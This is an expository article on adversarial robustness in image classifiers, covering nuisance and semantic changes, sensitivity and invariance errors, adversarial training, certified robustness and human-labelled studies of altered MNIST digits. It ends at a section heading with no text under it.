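# Which changes to an image should leave a classifier's answer unchanged

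## Which changes should matter to an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "bicycle". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. A useful classifier gives the same label to different photographs of the same bird, even though the pixels change when the light shifts, the camera moves or a twig crosses the wing. It also has to change its answer when the picture changes in a way that matters, and one extra pen stroke can be enough. Anyone who wants to train or test a classifier for this behaviour must first specify which changes matter.

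Whether a change to an image should matter to a classifier depends on the task. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. If a photograph of a yellow bird is edited to make its plumage red, the correct label for that task is still "bird". For an app that names species, the same edit can change the correct label. A *nuisance change* is a change to an image that leaves its true label the same for the task in hand, and a *semantic change* is one that alters its true label for that task.

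In security, too, which changes matter depends on the task. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish an attacker whose altered picture must still show a particular person from one who can use a picture of any cat. Swapping one cat for another is a nuisance change for a cat detector, but replacing a person's face with someone else's is a semantic change for a face recognition system.

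### The oracle and the two errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a *labelling oracle*, O, which gives the true label of any image, or ⊥ ("none of these") if the image has no label in the task. In practice the oracle is a panel of people. Brown and colleagues asked several workers whether each picture was unambiguously a bird, unambiguously a bicycle, or "ambiguous / not obvious", and kept only the pictures on which all of them agreed. Tramèr and colleagues required only 70% agreement when they tested altered digits. Whether an image has a true label can therefore depend on the choice of voting rule. If 80% of a panel calls an image a 5, it has a label under the 70% rule but not under the rule that everyone must agree.

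Write f for the classifier, x for the original image and x′ for an altered version. The *perturbation set* S(x) is the set of altered versions of x on which the classifier must give the same answer as on x. Somebody has to draw this set, and the oracle does not draw it for them. Suppose f labels x correctly to begin with. It can then go wrong on x′ in two ways:

- A *sensitivity error*: f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x). The answer changed and the true label did not.
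- An *invariance error*: f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x). The true label changed and the answer did not.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues set out these two definitions in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and Tramèr and colleagues added the condition that O(x′) must not be ⊥. Without that condition, scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it would count as an invariance error, even though no right answer exists. Jacobsen and colleagues also give an extreme example of why both kinds of error need to be counted. A classifier that answers "bird" to every picture makes no sensitivity errors, but it misses every semantic change that turns a bird into something else.

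The choice of perturbation set affects which errors a classifier is likely to make. Suppose S(x) for a handwritten 3 includes thicker and fainter versions of the digit but no tilted ones. The classifier is then not trained to keep its answer when the 3 is tilted, and it may call the tilted 3 an 8, which is a sensitivity error. If S(x) is large enough to include an image that people read as a 5, a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere in S(x) must call that 5 a 3. This is an invariance error, and it becomes more likely the better the classifier is trained to meet the requirement.

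Tramèr and colleagues show when no intermediate size for S(x) works. Let S(x) contain every image within some distance ε of x, and let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image with a different label. If some harmless version of x lies farther away than ε*(x), then any ε large enough to include that version also includes an image with a different label. Only a distance that ranks every same-label image closer to x than every other-label image avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

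### Nuisance variables in computer vision

Computer vision researchers studied nuisances before anyone set a bound ε on the size of a change. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) modelled an image as produced by a scene and a set of nuisances, and looked for features of the image that stay constant when only the nuisances vary. In *Visual Representations*, Soatto and Chiuso (2014) gave viewpoint, partial occlusion and illumination as examples, but noted that the list depends on the task. Illumination is needed, for instance, to tell the time of day from a photograph. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how networks learn features, acknowledged that it is often hard to know in advance which variations will be relevant, and that one set of features may have to serve several tasks.

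Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, later made the idea exact. They define a random quantity n that affects the image as a nuisance for the task y if the mutual information I(y; n) is 0, which means that knowing n gives no information about the label. They prove that for any collection of labelled images there is some n, independent of the label, such that the label and n together determine the image completely. A clean split between what matters and everything else therefore always exists, but the theorem doesn't show how to find n. The definition also depends on the statistics of a collection, unlike the oracle, which depends on people's judgement. If every bicycle in the collection stands on tarmac and every bird sits in a tree, the background predicts the label perfectly, so it is not a nuisance under this definition, though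 any person on the panel would disregard it.

### Pixel distance as a stand-in for meaning

From about 2014, much of the field used "no large change in the pixels" as a shortcut for "no change in meaning". Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with one of three norms. The ℓ0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, however many others also change. A *pixel-distance limit* ε caps one of these distances, usually with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

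Nearly all the experiments use one of three collections of images.

| Dataset | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits 0 to 9, in grey on a plain background | 70,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, 60,000 of them for training |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes, among them birds, cats, ships and trucks | 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels |
| ImageNet | Full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them single species or breeds | About 1.3 million training images |

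Researchers call MNIST and CIFAR-10 toy datasets. Jacobsen and colleagues say this is because MNIST's pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and its classes lie far apart, which is unusual for vision problems. CIFAR-10 contains real photographs, but they are thumbnails with little room for background or detail, and its ten classes are coarse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifiers score 99.5% on CIFAR-10, against 91.0% on ImageNet. Both toy datasets are popular largely because training on them takes little compute, but success on either is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on full-size photographs.

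The turn to pixel distance began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a correctly classified image a chosen wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Images altered this way became known as adversarial examples. The finding counts as a failure of the network only on the premise, stated in the paper, that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". That premise is hard to dispute for barely visible changes.

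Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set a limit on the distance between the original and changed images instead of minimising it, and gave a reason for the limit. A digital image often stores 8 bits per pixel and so discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. If no pixel changes by enough to be recorded, a classifier should not change its answer. This is a sound argument for an ℓ∞ limit of about 1/255. In their MNIST experiments, however, they used the same kind of limit with ε = 0.25, roughly 64 brightness levels out of 255. They justified this value informally, on the ground that the digits are essentially black and white and people still read them easily, rather than by the precision of the sensor.

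Convenience helped, because under an ℓ∞ limit a single calculation gives a good approximation to the most damaging change. It finds the direction that raises the classifier's error for each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that followed the same rules, taking a random test image and searching for an error within an ℓp limit ε. They thought these rules were poorly motivated. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large change under any of these norms.

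### Training and testing against the worst case

A classifier can do well on average over harmless changes and still fail on some of them. Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, applied random tilts, stretches and shifts to MNIST digits and measured a network's average confidence in the right answer. Their best network's average stayed at 0.9 or above for mild and medium distortions. A directed search still found slight distortions of a 2 that the network classified as a 7, an 8 or a 3.

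*Adversarial training* builds that kind of search into the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, y for the label of the original image, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer on x′ moves away from y. The inner search starts from a point in S(x), takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back into the set if the step leaves it, and repeats. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the image the search found. Random noise is a poor substitute for the search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on noise of the same maximum size, and these networks still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits,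 while adversarial training lowered the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The y in the formula is the label of x, and the procedure gives x′ the same label without checking that it still applies. Goodfellow and colleagues described the method as querying a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". If S(x) holds only nuisance changes, the copied labels are all correct. Otherwise some may be wrong, and adversarial training, which searches S(x) for the images with the highest loss, may teach the network those wrong labels. Mądry and colleagues wanted S(x) to capture perceptual similarity, but they used the ℓ∞ ball and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

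The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under the worst change found within the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel, who compared 186 adversarially trained models in July 2026, reports 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. That model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. Robust ImageNet models average 46.69% at a limit of 4/255. These scores cannot detect invariance errors, because both training and scoring assume that every image in S(x) has the same label as x.

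"Worst change found" also leaves open that a better search would find a worse one. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that turned out weaker than reported once someone attacked them harder. *Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that f gives the same answer everywhere in S(x). In randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier labels many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise of strength σ added, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

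R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. Since p and q are estimates from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. On ImageNet, 49% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5, and 12% at radius 3.

Instead of sampling, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a network whose output can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input. If a two-class network's score is |f(x)| away from the value where the label flips, the label must therefore stay the same for all inputs within a distance of |f(x)|/K. The ImageNet networks in the paper have one to two billion parameters, far more than earlier networks of this type.

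In both methods, the shape of the set comes from the mathematics. Cohen and colleagues prove that if one knows only the class probabilities under Gaussian noise, the changes one can certify against form exactly an ℓ2 ball. Recent work such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still defines robustness over that ball. A certificate is a theorem about f and S(x) that does not involve O, so it can be valid even when S(x) contains images that people would label differently from x. Tramèr and colleagues found that this was true of a certified MNIST classifier.

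### Sets made by a generator

Nothing in the training formula obliges S(x) to be a ball of pixels. A designer can write down a list of transformations, such as small rotations, though the list will cover only what its author thought of. Another option is a *generator*, a trained model that turns a list of numbers, sometimes together with an input image or a text, into an image. The list of numbers is the *latent code*, written z, and changing it changes the picture. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, feed an image x and a code z to a generator g and define

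S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Here ε limits how much the code z can change, instead of limiting the pixels directly. A small change in z can relight an entire room, which alters almost every pixel but leaves the objects in the room unchanged.

Whether the moves are of that kind depends on what the generator has learned. A pixel ball contains every image within its radius by definition, but a generator may be unable to produce some kinds of lighting. The set then has poor *coverage*, meaning that it includes too little of the real nuisance variation. The generator may also produce an image whose true label has changed, while the training procedure treats the change as label-preserving. This is a *false accept*, and detecting one requires a judgement from the oracle.

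## Handwritten digits: small pixel changes that alter the digit

By 2019 many researchers thought robust classification of MNIST digits was nearly solved. Adversarially trained networks classified about nine in ten digits correctly at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and strong robustness at limits that large was not possible on any other image dataset. This is partly because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so a classifier can first round each one to black or white. Rounding usually removes changes smaller than about 0.5, which makes the classifier highly robust under ℓ∞ without special training.

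Jacobsen and colleagues used this rounding classifier to show that such robustness can make a classifier miss changes that alter the digit. An image of a 1 can be altered so that people read it as a 4 without any pixel crossing the rounding threshold of 0.5. The two images are then identical after rounding, so the classifier labels both as 1, which is an invariance error. Further training cannot fix this, because the network receives the same rounded input both times.

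They also built an artificial case that can be worked out by hand. The task is to tell which of two spheres a point in 500 dimensions lies on. The spheres have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures how far a point lies from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points. Yet a point on the inner sphere can move outwards along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, so its true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. A point on the outer sphere can move towards the centre in the 490 measured coordinates and away from it in the ignored ones, so the answer changes while the point stays on its sphere. Each attack works from only one sphere, so a tester who looked only for sensitivity errors would find none on the inner sphere.

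The name "invariance-based adversarial example" comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because the attack is trivial without one, since any ordinary 3 that the classifier misclassifies as an 8 would count as an altered 8. They could then ask whether commonly used perturbation sets contain images of a different digit.

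### Turning an 8 into a 3

The attack looks for the smallest change that makes people read a different digit. It needs no access to any classifier, and the same images then test every model. Tramèr and colleagues chose this design mainly because human labels are expensive. The ℓ0 version tries to change as few pixels as possible. Starting from an 8, it works as follows.

1. Collect the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
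2. Make many variants of each one by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. The attack assumes that these variants keep their labels.
3. Pick the variant that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group the marked pixels into clusters.
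5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. A generator trained on digits scores how plausible each result is as a member of its class, which spares people from inspecting every candidate.

The example has three clusters of changed pixels, which give eight combinations, but only one cluster changes which digit people see. The other two only make the image more like the particular 3 that the search found. Dropping unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from their originals in an average of 25.9 out of 784 pixels.

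The ℓ∞ version is simpler because the limit on changes applies to each pixel separately. The program picks a target digit that suits the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, finds the variant of that digit closest to the original, and moves each pixel towards it by at most ε. Both versions take minutes per image, and both assume that comparing images pixel by pixel is meaningful, which is plausible for centred digits on a plain background.

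Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images with each version of the attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the pixel limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Altered images | Made by | Label changed |
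|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (ℓ0) | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of people agreed on each of the other two. The gap between 37% and 88% at the limit of 0.4 suggests that the program misses most of the label changes the limit allows, so the automated figures are better read as a lower bound.

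The counts for the ℓ0 images do not add up. The paper lists 55 images with a new agreed label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, a total of 107 for 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same experiment a year earlier, give 48, 34 and 18 in their text, but their table gives 55% instead of 48. For the limit of 0.3, their text gives 14 images with a new label and their table gives 21%. Most likely, 48 and 14 count only the images that reached 70% agreement, while 55 and 21 also include images on which the new digit was just the most common answer. Under the stricter rule, the program changed the label of about half the ℓ0 images and one in seven at 0.3.

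### Robust classifiers keep the old digit

Both papers then ran existing classifiers on the images whose most common human label had changed. The table compares each classifier's robust accuracy, as Tramèr and colleagues report it, with its agreement with people on these images. "ABS" stands for analysis by synthesis, a method that compares an image with a learned model of each digit. Binary-ABS rounds the pixels first. "ℓ0 Sparse" is a defence against changes to a few pixels. An asterisk marks changes that were larger than those the classifier was designed to resist, or of a different kind.

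| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 limit of 25 pixels | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ0 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 8% | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS | 43% | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 0% | 92% | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
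| Adversarial training, ℓ2 limit 2 | 40% | 1% | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

All six classifiers agree with people on 99% of unaltered digits, so ordinary test accuracy does not show how they differ on altered ones. On the altered digits, every defended classifier does worse than the undefended one. The two with the highest robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 got every label-changing image wrong at that limit. Among the defended classifiers, however, the more robust ones do not always agree with people less. Binary-ABS resists ℓ0 attacks best but agrees with people more often than ℓ0 Sparse does. The samples are also small, and the percentages at 0.3 appear to rest on 21 images, so one image changes a score by almost five points.

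The measured harm from the defences depends on which undefended network they are compared with. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images at 0.3, no better than several of the defended networks. The 2020 version used a stronger undefended network, of the common ResNet-18 design, and the defended networks did clearly worse than it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) made a fairer comparison by testing one network design with and without adversarial training. The network agreed with people on 80.0% of the hand-made digits from the 2020 study before adversarial training, and on 57.9% after training at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

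In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a certified classifier, with a proof that it returns the original label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 automated images at that limit, including those that people still read as the original digit. It returned the original label for 96% of them and matched people on 63%. On the hand-made images it matched people on 12%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. A classifier that always returned the original label would score about the same, because people gave a new label to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is still valid because it doesn't depend on what people see.

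### Why no single limit fits

Choosing a better ε would not solve the problem, because a change that preserves the digit can have a larger pixel distance than one that alters it. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel gives an ℓ∞ distance close to 1, because some pixels go from black to white, while a change of 0.4 can produce a different digit. An ε large enough to allow the shift would also allow nearly every image.

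Tramèr and colleagues call this *distance-oracle misalignment*. A distance d is aligned with the labelling oracle O if, whenever x and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has a different one,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

A distance is misaligned if even one triple of images breaks the rule. An aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, and the paper's proof of this lemma is short.

1. Suppose d is aligned. Choose one reference image for each digit, a₀ to a₉.
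2. Take any new image x that people would read as a digit, say a 7.
3. The image x has the same label as a₇ and a different label from the other nine references. Alignment therefore gives d(x, a₇) < d(x, aᵢ) for every i other than 7.
4. The nearest reference to x is a₇, so a program that returns the label of the nearest reference answers 7.

These steps don't depend on which image x is, so the program correctly labels every image that people can label. Ten labelled examples and an aligned distance would be enough to build a perfect digit classifier. Conversely, given a perfect classifier f, the distance d(x, x′) that equals 0 when f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise is aligned.

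The lemma concerns perfect alignment over all images, so it rules out a simple formula, written without knowledge of the task, that separates nuisance changes from semantic ones everywhere. It allows a distance that is right most of the time, or right near the images that matter, and such a distance might be much easier to build than a perfect classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed a similar problem in practice. Some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, so a limit that is safe for one digit may be too loose for another.

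### Features that are too robust

The classifiers in the table read 99% of ordinary digits correctly, which is surprising because they ignore changes large enough to turn an 8 into a 3. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by the kinds of image missing from MNIST. A network can give a constant answer within ε of every training image as long as no two training images of different digits are too close together. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so both the training and test sets lack images that fall between two digits.

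That explains how a network can fit the training data. To do well on new test digits, it must also have found a feature that people ignore but that predicts the label and survives large changes. Tramèr and colleagues call this an *overly robust feature* and illustrate it with a task that depends mainly on two numbers.

Let z be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first number, x₁, is z/2, and its sign defines the true label. The second number, x₂, is also +1 or −1. In the real world, x₂ matches z only slightly more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble a data set tend to remove unusual cases, and in the resulting data set x₂ matches z about 95% of the time.

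Suppose we train a classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.99 in each number. A classifier that relies on x₁ fails completely, since x₁ is only 0.5 from zero and an attacker can always flip its sign. One that relies on x₂ keeps its answer under every allowed change, because 1 − 0.99 is still positive, and its robust accuracy on the tidied data is about 95%. Adversarial training at this limit therefore favours x₂, which has almost nothing to do with the label. An attacker can then change the true label by flipping the sign of x₁ while the classifier's answer stays the same, so under this attack the classifier agrees with the oracle 0% of the time.

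The full version of the task adds many more numbers, each weakly related to the label. An ordinary classifier adds up these weak clues, so a tiny change to all of them at once can reverse its answer. Sensitivity errors and invariance errors thus both arise because the data set contains clues that predict the label within it but are of little use elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues suggest an example of an overly robust clue in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and noise of 0.4 hardly affects it.

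The example also suggests a remedy. If the designer knows that x₂ is irrelevant, randomising it during training forces the classifier to rely on x₁. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the image slightly and then adds the worst ℓ∞ change. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as ε grew, which is desirable because at large limits high scores require wrong answers. The added rotations and shifts also made the networks agree with people more often on the label-changing images, although those trained at large limits still agreed less often than the undefended network.

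### Whether a smaller limit avoids the problem

One could reply that a limit of 0.4 is too large. Limits on colour photographs are far smaller. The usual one for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes changes of that size as imperceptible. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) notes more generally that typical limits are often much smaller than the distance between classes.

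This reply is right for limits near the threshold of visibility, where the perturbation set almost certainly contains no false accepts. But the distance between classes is a weak guide to how large a limit can safely be, because it is measured only between images in the same collection. The relevant distance is from an image to the nearest one that people would label differently, and the altered digits above show that this distance can be much smaller.

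Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks of one design at ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4 and tested them all on the label-changing images. Agreement with people fell as the training limit rose, and even networks trained at limits below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended network did. Yet training gives little protection against sensitivity errors beyond the limit used. A network trained at 0.2 got only 6% of digits right under attacks of size 0.3, but it still made more invariance errors at 0.3 and above than an undefended network.

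Misalignment does not explain this finding. A set with a limit of 0.1 presumably contains no image of a different digit, so training at that limit does not teach the network wrong labels. The network must also be losing sensitivity to changes outside the set. Perhaps a network that has learned to ignore faint strokes also gives too little weight to stronger ones. The evidence from digits is thin because it comes from one network design and a few dozen images.

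Better evidence of such spreading comes from a field where a program can compute the true answers. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) studied networks that find minimum spanning trees. The input is a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, and the network must identify the set of links with the lowest total weight that keeps all the points connected. Attaching a second graph through a single new link provably leaves the correct answer for every original link unchanged, but attaching it through two links creates a loop, and an original link may then drop out of the tree.

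Dong and Qin trained networks to ignore the single-link attachments, using only these harmless edits. The share of them that wrongly changed a network's answer fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method. But the networks also responded to fewer of the two-link attachments that changed the correct answer, down from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Accuracy on unedited graphs of the training size hardly changed. The networks also still responded to about 99.5% of the edits that changed the correct answer by lowering the weight of one existing link, so a test using only those edits would have missed the decline.

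This trade-off was avoidable in the task. When Dong and Qin split each graph into its natural blocks and ran an ordinarily trained network on each block separately, no harmless edit changed an answer, and the response to the two-link attachments was 98.1%. Splitting works because we know from graph theory exactly which parts of the input can affect which answers, but nobody has a comparable rule for the strokes of a digit.

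Perturbation sets for graphs can also easily include label changes if they limit the number of edits without considering their effect. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) used synthetic graphs in which the true class of a point follows from known probabilities. In one setting, the set allowed up to two more link changes than the point had links. For 99.4% of the points tested, that set contained a graph in which the point's true class was different. That limit is high enough to rewire the point completely, but limiting the number of changed links is a standard choice in that field.

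Some results seem to point the other way. Tramèr and colleagues cite work which found that, in adversarially trained networks, it is hard to find two images of different classes with nearly the same internal scores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that look different from a given one but that a network treats as equivalent, and asked people to sort them into 12 categories. People recognised the images from a robust network significantly more often than those from a standard network. These searches include images much further from the original than a small pixel limit allows, and over that range standard networks may well ignore stranger changes than robust ones do. Neither result shows how a network responds when someone adds one stroke to a digit.

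Robustness also does not make a classifier fully match human judgement. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a generator to make 1,008 images on which pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for the images. Each classifier was tested on images designed to split two of the other models. It predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than the majority answer of other participants did. The same was true of 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images.

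### Attempts to reduce both errors

The direct approach is to train on label-changing images with their new labels. Rauter and colleagues tried this with 500 digits from the automated attack. They first used the labels the program had assigned, and a normally trained network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. This fits the human study, in which many of the program's images kept their original label. The researchers then asked ten people to label the 500 images and used the most common answer for each.

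Even with human labels, the order of training mattered. When a network went through adversarial training first and then trained on the relabelled digits, its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training on adversarial images and relabelled digits together worked better.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | Agreement with people on label-changing digits |
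|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, joint training lowers robust accuracy by about 10 points and raises agreement with people by 13. It is the best of the methods tested when between 43% and 90% of the attacks on a classifier are label-changing. A jointly trained network is still less responsive to a changed digit than a network with no defence. Rauter and colleagues report scores of 87% and 76% at one earlier point in the training run, but the scores fluctuated, and choosing the best point afterwards overstates the method's performance.

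Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, tried to change the distance measure itself. Their network learns an internal space in which related images lie close together and images of different classes lie far apart. Accuracy on automated label-changing attacks rose from 85.67% to 87.80%, with almost no loss on other attacks. The gain is hard to interpret because the short paper describes no human labelling of its altered digits, and its training rule pulls each altered digit towards the original, which is the wrong direction for a digit whose label really changed.

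Addepalli and colleagues studied the same problem on CIFAR-10. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute the drop to conflicting training signals. In their example, a frog image altered at the larger limit looks partly like a deer, but the model is still trained to label it "frog".

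One method trains the network to give the same answer on an altered image as on the original when the alteration is meant to preserve the label. The search for a damaging change must then also keep the image similar to the original, according to a learned measure of visual similarity. When the label may have changed, the method instead trains the network towards a blend of its answers on the original and on a more strongly altered version. Accuracy on unaltered images was 80.24%, close to the 80.47% of the best comparable method. Robust accuracy at 16/255, against attacks that tend to preserve the label, rose from 27.20% to 29.56%.

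No person checks the labels during this training. The network's own answer on the strongly altered image is used in place of the oracle's, which is reasonable only to the extent that the network already classifies images as people do. Addepalli and colleagues state that a classifier should ideally follow the oracle when the label changes, but they left that goal out of their evaluation because the labels are hard to obtain. Their results therefore show fewer sensitivity errors at a larger limit, but the number of invariance errors is unknown. They also observed that high-contrast pictures keep their label under much larger changes than low-contrast ones, which is another reason to doubt that one ε suits a whole collection.

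The definition of an invariance error also excludes images that no longer show anything. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, clearly visible changes to pictures from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while forcing the classifier to keep its original answer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier stayed at 100%, while a separate recognition program used in place of human viewers fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people found the same gap. The oracle would answer "none of these" for many of these pictures, but a classifier limited to ten digits or ten objects cannot give that answer.

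## Photographs: why distance between images is a poor guide to meaning

Photographs contain far more pixels than images of digits, and a change in lighting alters nearly all of them. The ℓ2 distance adds up these small changes, so a slightly brighter photograph can be as far from the original as one with a different object in place of the first.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If n values each change by an amount a, the ℓ2 distance between the original and changed images is a√n. The table applies this formula to three changes. For the repainted patch, a is the root-mean-square difference.

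| Change | Values changed | Change per value | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the whole picture | 150,528 | 0.05 | 19.4 | 0.05 |
| Repaint a patch of 40 × 40 pixels | 4,800 | 0.28 | 19.4 | 0.28 or more |
| Move every value by 4/255, the usual limit for robust ImageNet classifiers | 150,528 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 0.016 |

The patch covers about 3% of the picture, which is enough to replace one small object with another. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a real photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. For comparison, they also showed the original photograph with random noise of the same ℓ2 size. If a classifier labels the original a goldfinch and keeps its answer under every change of that size, it must also label the pineapple a goldfinch. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took a distance of 22.

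An ℓ∞ distance limit of 0.1 separates the first two rows, allowing the brighter picture and excluding the repainted one. But it also excludes a shadow that darkens one corner by 0.3 and a twig across the bird's wing.

The changes an ℓ2 limit allows also depend on the size of the image. On a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, with only 3,072 values, the same brightening gives a distance of 2.8. Cohen and colleagues certified an ℓ2 radius of 3 for 12% of ImageNet test images. At 224 × 224 pixels, that radius covers a uniform brightening of only about 2 levels out of 255. It also covers a change of 0.28 per value in a 6 × 6 pixel patch, but a patch that size is far too small to show a pineapple.

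The limits used in practice are therefore much too small to include the examples from Tramèr and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, and argued that the conflict between the two kinds of error would appear on photographs once researchers could train strongly robust photograph classifiers. By 2024, CIFAR-10 classifiers were robust enough to test this prediction at the usual limit of 8/255.

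### Attacked photographs that people misread

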